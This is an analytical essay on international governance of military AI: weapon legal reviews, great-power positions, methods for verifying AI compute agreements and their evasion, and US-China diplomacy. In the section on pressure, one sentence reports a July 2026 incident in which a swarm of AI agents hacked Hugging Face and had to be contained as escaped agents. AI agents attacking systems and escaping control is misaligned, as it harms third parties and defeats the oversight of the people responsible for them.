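Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects.

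A review of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on test data. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95 percent of military lorries and mistakes only 2 percent of civilian vehicles for them. In an area with 20 military lorries and 980 civilian vehicles, it would target 19 of the lorries and about 20 civilian vehicles, so roughly half of its targets would be civilian. A reviewer might approve the drone based on the two percentages alone, but might not if they also had to consider where the army would use it. If a state published its review method, outsiders could see whether its reviewers have to consider this, without learning the drone's actual error rates.

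Researchers usually estimate that only about 20 states have a known procedure for these reviews, and fewer have described it in public. Governments almost always keep the results secret. A state asked for its method could just send a copy of Article 36 and the name of a legal office. It could also review a drone once and then change the targeting software every month, which is why the missing paragraph on modified weapons is important. In September, the United States also named that paragraph as work still to be done.

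**Exchanging test practices.** The December draft recommends testing autonomous weapons in realistic simulations of the places where forces will use them. If two armies compared their practices, each could learn whether the other's tests include jamming, bad weather and civilians who behave unexpectedly. The public might learn nothing, since governments can hold such exchanges in private. A state could also present only its best-tested system, or describe a standard that its engineers routinely skip when a war is going badly.

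The Pentagon's operational testing office goes further than the draft. It publishes a yearly report that names weapons and describes some of their faults, though it keeps certain details in a restricted version. In May 2025 the Trump administration cut the office's staff by about half. A government can reduce voluntary openness in this way without breaking a promise.

The December draft would require effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Because the procedures are internal, a state would not have to tell other countries about these incidents. The requirement might not cover an autonomous drone that lost contact and crashed in a neighbouring country, if it had broken no law of war. A state could also blame the operator each time and never record a software fault.

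No government appears to publish regular reports on failures of autonomous weapons, but an older case shows that it is possible. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain published its investigation the next year. The report described the classification error, the jet's missing identification signal and the Patriot crew's training without disclosing the software, and other armies could learn from it. A government that wants to hide its accidents can still classify even this much detail as secret.

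### Why the big powers held back

Russia's position has changed least. At the September meeting, its delegate said existing law already covered weapons that use AI, saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The delegate also argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians. Russia has an obvious military reason to avoid new rules, because it is trying out autonomous drones in Ukraine. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Dutch did not invite it to the Hague summit.

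China has been less consistent. It endorsed the Hague document but not those from Seoul and A Coruña, and it has explained these choices only in general terms. Beijing prefers the UN to groups led by Washington and its allies, but it endorsed the Hague document despite that preference. The Seoul document also called for human involvement in nuclear decisions and the steps that inform them. China accepted a narrower promise in Lima two months later, so the wider wording may have been an obstacle. China probably also held back because it believes secrecy protects the weaker side.

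Under Biden, the United States promoted voluntary rules but opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Trump's officials also oppose such a treaty, and they object more broadly to any UN role in governing AI. But in September the American delegate proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, calling them a "confidence building and transparency measure". The administration seems willing to compare practices with other governments as long as doing so remains voluntary.

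EU governments are more willing to let international bodies set rules, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a binding protocol immediately. France was open to negotiations but said it would accept a weaker mandate to keep everyone involved. The Netherlands co-sponsors the military AI resolution and provided the chair of the expert group. It argued in *UNGA 1C80*, its statement to the First Committee, that AI could protect civilians "in the right hands" and endanger them in the wrong ones. France's vote on nuclear command suggests that EU governments become more cautious when a resolution concerns their most sensitive weapons.

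### Whether voluntary promises change anything

Supporters of voluntary norms can point to gradual progress in the CCW, whose members adopted 11 short guiding principles in 2019. India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, said in September that the new elements built on those principles and made them concrete. The United States, China and Russia all joined that consensus. Shared terms also make evasion easier to notice, because a government that has accepted a description of autonomous weapons will find it harder to claim that its own drone doesn't fit the description.

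The UN Register of Conventional Arms, set up in 1991, is a useful precedent. States voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. More than 100 states a year reported in the early 2000s, but far fewer do now. The register shows that rivals will sometimes disclose military information without a treaty, but can easily stop. It also covers hardware that other countries could often have counted anyway.

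Critics argue that voluntary norms bind only governments that were already open, and the record of the past three years mostly supports them. China endorsed the Hague document in 2023, but the PLA still hasn't published rules for approving an autonomous weapon. The United States has kept its directive public despite refusing to endorse the A Coruña document. In both cases, domestic politics and military habits explain how open the government is better than its decision on endorsement does. Türkiye said explicitly that it joined the September consensus on the condition that the text created no new obligations and didn't require anyone to share source code or training data.

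A binding protocol wouldn't necessarily make states more open, because Russia could decline to join it and a party could answer a vague legal duty with a vague report. The experts who start work in 2027 might get more information from a short voluntary form with precise questions, such as how many autonomous weapons a state reviewed that year, whether it reviewed them again after software updates, and how many serious accidents it investigated. Other governments would still need a way to check the answers, but they could at least see which questions a state chose not to answer.

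## Whether AI programmes can be checked without exposing their secrets

Governments have verified limits on missiles and nuclear material for decades, but they have no agreed way to verify anything about AI. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2023. Most track the chips in data centres, so they are much better suited to checking the training of a large civilian model than the software inside a weapon.

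### The transparency-security trade-off

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for both. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the real problem is that inspections can also expose a state's military weaknesses. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could always admit enough inspectors to show that it was complying. But a visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also show an attacker how to get past its defences. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping to the agreement.

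Suppose State A wants to check whether State B is building a banned weapon, and B will comply if it would have at least a 60 percent chance of being caught cheating. A's satellites give a 20 percent chance. Each military base that B opens to inspectors adds 10 percentage points, so B must open at least four. But once A has seen more than six bases, it knows enough about B's defences to be tempted to attack, so the two can agree only on four, five or six. If the bases hold more sensitive secrets, and A would be tempted after seeing only three, the two can't agree on any number.

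Iraq was in roughly this position after the Gulf War of 1991. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could confirm this only by searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Other scholars attribute the failure of arms control more to domestic politics, but the trade-off would also make any agreement harder to defend at home.

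### How satellites and the INF Treaty eased the problem

A state can escape the trade-off if its rival can see enough from outside. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of American and Soviet missiles failed, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could reliably count missiles in fixed silos. In the example above, better satellites would raise A's chance of catching B from 20 to 60 percent without B having to open any bases.

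Satellites could not reliably track the missiles banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because their launchers could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile plant on each side. The Americans also designed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the Soviet plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some cheating might escape notice.

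Many proposals for AI involve developing an equivalent of that sensor, a device that would check one agreed fact and reveal nothing else. This is harder than it was for missiles because AI has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how dual use affects the prospects for arms control.

### How much computing there is to check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that a state used its declared chips as it said and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

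Projects of that size are easier to check because they need so much hardware. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H200, and assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed in practice. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations

This is the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. With 1,000 chips, the same work would take about ten months.

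The calculation also shows how complete an operator's records must be. In a year, the 10,000 chips could do about twelve times the work the project requires, so an operator that could hide 8 percent of the chips' running time could hide the whole project. It could also claim that its chips reach only 30 percent of their top speed when they reach 40, and secretly use the difference.

### Counting chips and data centres

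Governments could start counting chips today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which each country declares its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would check that a random sample of those chips was present, and cameras would show whether anyone removed any. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so monitors could track new chips from the production line. American exporters already have to investigate their buyers, but the information from those checks goes only to the US government.

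Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, a hundred times the 10,000 in the calculation. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only about 15 percent of the chips.

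Satellites can find most data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling systems are unusually large for buildings of their size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size but none below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a site just small enough to go undetected could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a month.

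Chips could also report their location. A server would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Neither can travel faster than light, so if the round trip took five milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 750 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key, but a state that extracted the key could make another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a secure enough version was at least two years away. Counting and locating chips doesn't show what they are being used for.

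### Watching power use

Electricity records can help find data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, which an electricity company would notice. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data centre.

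A power meter in a known data centre can help distinguish training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers made 930 five-second recordings of a single H200 chip's power use. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four disguises, a detector trained only on the others still caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training.

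*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden within declared inference, and that over a long training run it would catch most offenders within a day. The only disguise that weakened the detector was varying the amount of real work in each training step. This is faster progress than Scher and Thiergart expected, since they thought classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to hide it.

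A power meter is similar to the INF sensor because it reveals few secrets. But the 97 percent result came from one chip in a laboratory. If inspectors took one reading from each of 10,000 chips at the same error rate, about 300 results would be wrong. A meter also can't show what a model is learning.

### Inspecting sites

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and examine the cables without any new technology. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares possible checks on AI one by one with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. Nuclear material can be detected by its radiation, but a hidden AI chip looks much like other computer equipment.

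Restricting the connections between chips could also limit what a data centre can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. A model with 100 billion weights may have to exchange about 200 gigabytes of corrections at each training step, whereas a 1,000-word answer takes only a few kilobytes. The groups could therefore serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. The method needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data.

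Site visits expose more than a meter does, especially if a data centre stands next to a laboratory or a command post. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. They also propose research on data centres in containers for armed forces that won't reveal where their computers are. Inspectors could examine a container before the armed forces moved it to a secret location, but they would then need a way to keep monitoring it without learning where it was.

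### Recording what chips compute

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the best-known proposal for recording the work of chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy whatever part of the model's weights was in the chip's memory and calculate a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data change in any way. The operator would keep the weights, and the inspector would see only the hash. The operator would later have to produce training records that account for the hash.

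Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips have been used to break the rules, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300), whether the operator has 10,000 chips or 10 million. If the share is only 0.1 percent, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent requires about 3,000. These figures assume that every chip used in a violation contains evidence of it. If half of those chips recorded nothing, the chance of success with 300 checks in the 1 percent case would fall to about 78 percent.

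Shavit worked out how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days. He assumed that the operator used H100s and that each chip saved its weights about once every ten days.

| Size of training run | Checks a year if there are 100,000 chips | Checks a year if there are 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 operations (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
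| 3 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

DeepSeek's V3 took slightly more computing than PaLM. Catching a run takes more checks when it uses fewer chips, either because the run is small or because the chips are faster. If the world had 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, it would take roughly twice as many inspectors.

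*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that no meters inside chips are yet reliable enough for an international agreement. Trust is another obstacle. Beijing would have to rely on software in Nvidia's chips and Washington on software in Huawei's, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Separate devices that record network traffic might avoid this problem, because the two sides could build them together from simpler parts. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices after only a few months of concentrated work, but they leave open the cost of doing this in many data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a secure gateway that would record all data entering and leaving a group of chips. The gateway is still a rough design, and it could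 not reveal computers that a state had never declared.

### Re-running samples of declared training

A state could also prove what it trained by handing over a record of the data, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals, repeat the training and check whether they got the same weights. If the record has 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 30, they need 3 percent of the original computing. If the state has faked 100 of the intervals, inspectors have a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If it has faked only one, perhaps to hide brief training in writing cyberweapons, the chance is 3 percent.

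Neither government would give the other its data and weights, so inspectors would need a neutral place to check them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides build and guard together. The operator would hash its data during training and later send the full data to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the hashes matched and test whether the training had followed the rules, and only the result would leave the building. Some Nvidia chips already have "confidential computing" features that could help, because they let two parties run an agreed program on private data that neither can read.

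No such data centre exists yet, and neither the United States nor China could easily be sure that the other had not tampered with it. The checks are also imperfect, because training twice on the same data may not give exactly the same weights. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues say one unsolved problem is how to detect data and code designed to fool such checks.

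Cryptography may eventually make it unnecessary to hand over the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove that an event happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is right in principle, but according to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some existing methods for certifying training work only on very small models. The paper's method saves a compact summary of the weights after every training step, and is fast enough to run during training.

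Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these problems together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues wrote that some of the available methods were more mature than others, and that the two countries would need more research and testing to find arrangements acceptable to both.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that meters cannot measure, such as a model's purpose or the existence of a secret site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers. In the 1990s Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

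The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people in a project know about a violation. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it and decides independently, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20. Military staff may be less likely to talk than company engineers, and China's National Intelligence Law may deter both. Harack and colleagues would therefore use whistleblowers to support other methods rather than rely on them alone.

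### Why small military models and covert sites are hard to verify

Many military systems need too little computing for these methods to detect. Suppose a model for recognising ships takes 10^21 operations to train, a ten-thousandth of the amount in the earlier calculation. Thirty-two chips working at the same rate would finish in less than a day. Shavit says his system can't cover small models, and gives software for terrorist drones as an example of the harm they could do. Once an army has trained a model, it can also copy the weights onto cheap computers like those in Russian drones.

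Small sites are also hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 1,000 H100s need the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. They can't rule out that a state trying hard to hide its chips could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult. As engineers learn to train strong models with less computing power, smaller sites will matter more.

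It is hard to inspect the weapons themselves without exposing their secrets. Inspectors who studied a drone's software to confirm that it can't attack without a human order might learn how to defeat it, and the owner could change the software after they left. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expect the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". None of the proposed methods could check compliance with the agreement on human control of military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

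### What governments could check now

The United States and China could start with large civilian data centres. Each could declare every site above 10 megawatts and the number of AI chips there, and compare the other's list with satellite images and electricity data. Inspectors could then read the serial numbers of a few hundred chips at each site and install cameras. Companies' own reports can't replace outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues. Inspections would show roughly how much computing power each country had at known sites, but not what it was used for.

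An agreement to stop would be easier to verify than one about what a model may learn. If both sides switched off certain chips, inspectors could confirm with simple meters that they stayed off. This could give each side quick proof that its rival had stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh found very important in their model of a race. But companies would lose the income from those chips, and a state could continue at a hidden site.

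Most of the other methods need testing by people trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and teams that attack the proposed devices. American and Chinese engineers could begin at one civilian data centre with a model whose weights are already public. Each team could try to hide a training run from the other's meters without putting either government's secrets at risk.

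## Whether pressure helps or hinders cooperation

The US government wants to know more about China's AI and to keep China from catching up. Some analysts and officials think pressure makes Beijing more willing to negotiate, while others think it makes Chinese programmes more secretive. Some distrust the talks themselves. Each view depends on a causal claim that can be tested, at least roughly, against events since 2024.

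### How pressure might help

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that there would be talks if China were leading (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). On this view, a country that is behind wants some protection from systems it can't yet match, and the leader can set the terms. Bessent expected to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

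Anthropic makes a related argument, summarised in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, that if Chinese models catch up, firms in both countries will rush out products and both governments will hesitate to regulate. This fits the models of AI races in which a developer that is far ahead can take more precautions. But American laboratories also race each other, so a longer lead over China might not give any of them extra time.

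Bessent's explanation does not fit the Geneva talks of May 2024 well. The United States was ahead then too, probably by more, but the meeting itself made little progress. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons did follow six months later. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, call Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 the turning point for reviving the dialogue. About five weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the escaped agents. Bessent proposed the incident channel in September. Fear of accidents that could hurt either country explains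 this timing at least as well as the American lead does.

Pressure might also help by giving Washington something to offer in negotiations. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that chip controls had failed and that the United States and China should strike an agreement on AI safety. He would consider loosening the controls in return. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, replies to this kind of argument that Beijing has been investing heavily in chips since 2014, long before the controls, and that imperfect controls can still delay China. That reply supports part of Mallaby's proposal, because Beijing would offer nothing in return for loosening controls that had failed.

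### How pressure might hinder

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks Washington makes technical talks harder when it publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would welcome mutual exchanges on incident reports and test methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that Washington alone had defined. Bessent's plan to spread American values sounds a lot like what Cai objects to.

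Xiao suggested in early September that Beijing and Washington avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which left Washington to shape most of the proposals.

Export controls can also shift chip purchases to the grey market. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this market is growing faster than the means of policing it. In a hypothetical case, China would buy 90,000 advanced chips a year through recorded sales and 10,000 through unrecorded ones without controls, but only 40,000, all smuggled, under a ban. China would then have much less computing power, but foreign analysts would have to estimate the whereabouts and use of 40,000 unrecorded chips instead of 10,000.

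Hawks can fairly answer that Chinese military secrecy is much older than the chip controls. The PLA wasn't publishing its rules for autonomous weapons before the controls began in October 2022 either. Chinese companies released some of their best models and most detailed papers while the controls were in force. The clearest sign of new concealment is that the PLA's contract notices went offline after American researchers had used them, but nobody has established why.

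### How talks might backfire

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Opinion doesn't follow party lines, since the Republican James Lankford supported the talks. Others worry more about bargaining than leaks. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology, and points to the Chinese delegation's focus on chips in Geneva. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) fears a "stable" relationship that restrains Washington while Chinese pressure continues. He would judge summits by whether China keeps its earlier promises.

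Several fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis also expected little from talks (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety*). Kevin Allison predicted at best a hotline, a working group or a framework for more talks, because Beijing cares most about protecting the Party. Emily Otto saw more common ground in the danger of losing control of an AI system, which both governments would want to prevent.

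Careful preparation can reduce the risk of leaks. Singer wants American officials to work out with AI developers what they can safely discuss, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. No secrets are publicly known to have leaked through the official AI talks, but this is weak reassurance because specialists have hardly met.

There is less evidence for the worry that Beijing could use talks to buy time, since talks did not stop Washington from adding restrictions. In October, less than a month after agreeing to the incident channel, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, as Xinhua reported. In November it tightened the chip rules.

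### What happened with cyber theft in 2014 and 2015

An older dispute shows that pressure can both halt talks and produce an agreement. In May 2014 the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In the late summer of 2015 American officials said they were preparing sanctions over the same kind of hacking. Within weeks, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets.

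Beijing could avoid the penalty threatened in 2015 by meeting the demand that came with it, but it had no such choice with the indictments. This may be why the threat and the indictments had such different effects, although Xi was also about to visit Washington in 2015 and wanted the visit to go well.

The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had begun to fall in mid-2014, before the agreement, so it is unclear how much the agreement itself achieved. It also didn't last. In 2018 a senior American official accused China of breaking it, and Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, regards it as pretty much gone.

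### September 2026: talks without chips

On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of running malicious distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng still met in New York twelve days later (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had left out export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi announced the AI incident channel that week.

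So Beijing will accept at least a small safety measure without getting chips in return, which many readers of the Geneva record would not have expected. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gave Lim and Kok a plausible explanation, that an alert system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

The New York meeting doesn't show that Beijing would accept anything burdensome on the same terms. The same officials dealt with AI and tariffs, so safety was not cleanly separated from trade, and that autumn's summitry also extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Beijing may have agreed to the channel partly to protect those gains.

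### November 2026: a new chip rule three days before a summit

The US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips on Monday 16 November. On Tuesday a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

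On Wednesday Xi welcomed Trump at Shenzhen's airport. He had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They met for about an hour on Thursday, the day the rule took effect. On Friday Bessent announced their understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

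This is good evidence against the claim that new controls make dialogue impossible, but poor evidence that they do no harm, because a friendly summit was likely to produce a friendly sentence about AI in any case. If, for example, the chance of such a sentence was eight in ten if the rule did damage and nine in ten if it did none, the sentence raises the odds that the rule did no damage by only one eighth.

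A meeting of specialists would have been a better test, since it takes more effort and is easier to cancel quietly. The exchange promised for November could have provided such a meeting, but the two governments had published no date for a separate session before the rule came out, so the session's apparent absence may be unrelated to the rule.

Beijing also had reasons unrelated to AI to hold back. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and Beijing may have been waiting until then to respond.

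The episode also does not support Bessent's claim that the American lead produces cooperation. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the two countries' rivalry had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI.

Events went differently in autumn 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its blacklist at the end of September to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year. A new American control shortly before a summit has therefore brought swift retaliation once and only threats once, and two cases are too few to establish a rule about timing.

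### The H200: permission to buy, but few orders

Lawder reported that by May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chips, though it was probably many years behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Beijing can also control how many American chips enter China, for instance by requiring buyers to take Chinese ones as well.

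Beijing evidently values permission to buy the H200 less than Washington had assumed, at least on these terms. Anyone who wants to exchange relief for openness would probably have to offer something better. Washington's conditions for the H200 concerned testing, resale and supply, and Chatham House mentions a 25 percent tariff. None of them required China to disclose anything about military AI, so the weak sales can't show how Beijing would respond to such an exchange.

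Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips abroad. If H200 orders rise after February 2027, when existing data centres need a licence to continue large rentals, companies were probably renting some chips they would otherwise have ordered.

### When outsiders learned something new

Neither the chip controls nor the official talks have produced any publicly known technical facts about the PLA's AI. The talks have produced policy statements, most importantly the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons. The controls give Washington more information about who rents chips, but it comes mostly from data centres and exporters subject to American rules, not from the Chinese government.

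Chinese companies have disclosed more when they were asked precise questions and wanted something in return. DeepSeek added details about its safety tests when reviewers for *Nature* asked for them. In South Korea, it changed its practices and accepted follow-up inspections, and its app returned to the stores. Italy's regulator made a similar demand of a company that cared less about the Italian market, and at first got a worse response. These cases all concerned civilian products, and the same method might not work on an army, because a company can explain where it stores users' data without exposing a weapon.

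Some disclosures came without foreign pressure. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a Chinese technical committee's public and realistic assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during the second Trump administration while official cooperation on policy broke down. Researchers can't disclose military secrets, but they can agree on terminology and methods of measurement.

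### Three ways to combine pressure and talks

| Design | Who favours it | What it needs | What outsiders might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety talks kept apart from trade disputes | MacCarthy and Schonander | Specialists who keep meeting when relations are bad | Test methods and warnings of accidents |
| Relief from controls in return for verified openness | Mallaby comes closest, with his safety pact | Relief Beijing wants and checks Washington trusts | Computing power at declared sites |
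| Pressure first | McGuire and Harding | A much longer American lead and few loopholes | Little until a later agreement |

MacCarthy and Schonander want the United States and China to discuss AI safety without negotiating. Each government would explain how it tests models for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, and would adopt precautions only because it thought them worthwhile. The talks would exclude chip controls and any American attempt to make China give up open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander compare this with the Cold War, when American and Soviet experts worked together on ways to monitor missiles.

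This design requires very little trust, and the September agreement suggests that it can start. But either side can walk out over an unrelated dispute, as China did in July 2024 when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks would be more likely to last if the same technical officials met on fixed dates, regardless of the trade negotiations. So far, however, economic officials from Washington and Beijing have led both sets of talks.

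Unlike separate talks, trading export controls for openness would give China a reason to disclose something it would otherwise keep secret, but it also meets the most resistance. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, and Harding opposes selling China more advanced chips on any terms. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* objects that governments historically didn't bargain with export controls, and that American law ties them to genuine national security concerns. If Washington grants an exemption in exchange for concessions, allies may wonder whether the original danger was real. The suspensions of October 2025 show that the administration will trade controls anyway, though it got minerals rather than openness.

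If Washington traded chips for inspections of Chinese data centres, China could stop the inspections and keep the chips. At 10,000 chips every three months, it would have 40,000 after a year, and nobody could take them back. The Institute for Security and Technology already considers the H200's conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China. Renting China access to chips in a third country would be safer, because the operator can cut off a customer the same day. The November rule may have made such a deal easier to design by letting Washington grant or refuse licences for rented computing.

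The offer would also lose value as China's own chip industry improves. Harding cites analysts who think a shortage of computing power will hold back Chinese AI for only another 24 to 36 months. Inspectors could check civilian data centres much more easily than weapons, so even a successful trade would leave most of the PLA's AI hidden.

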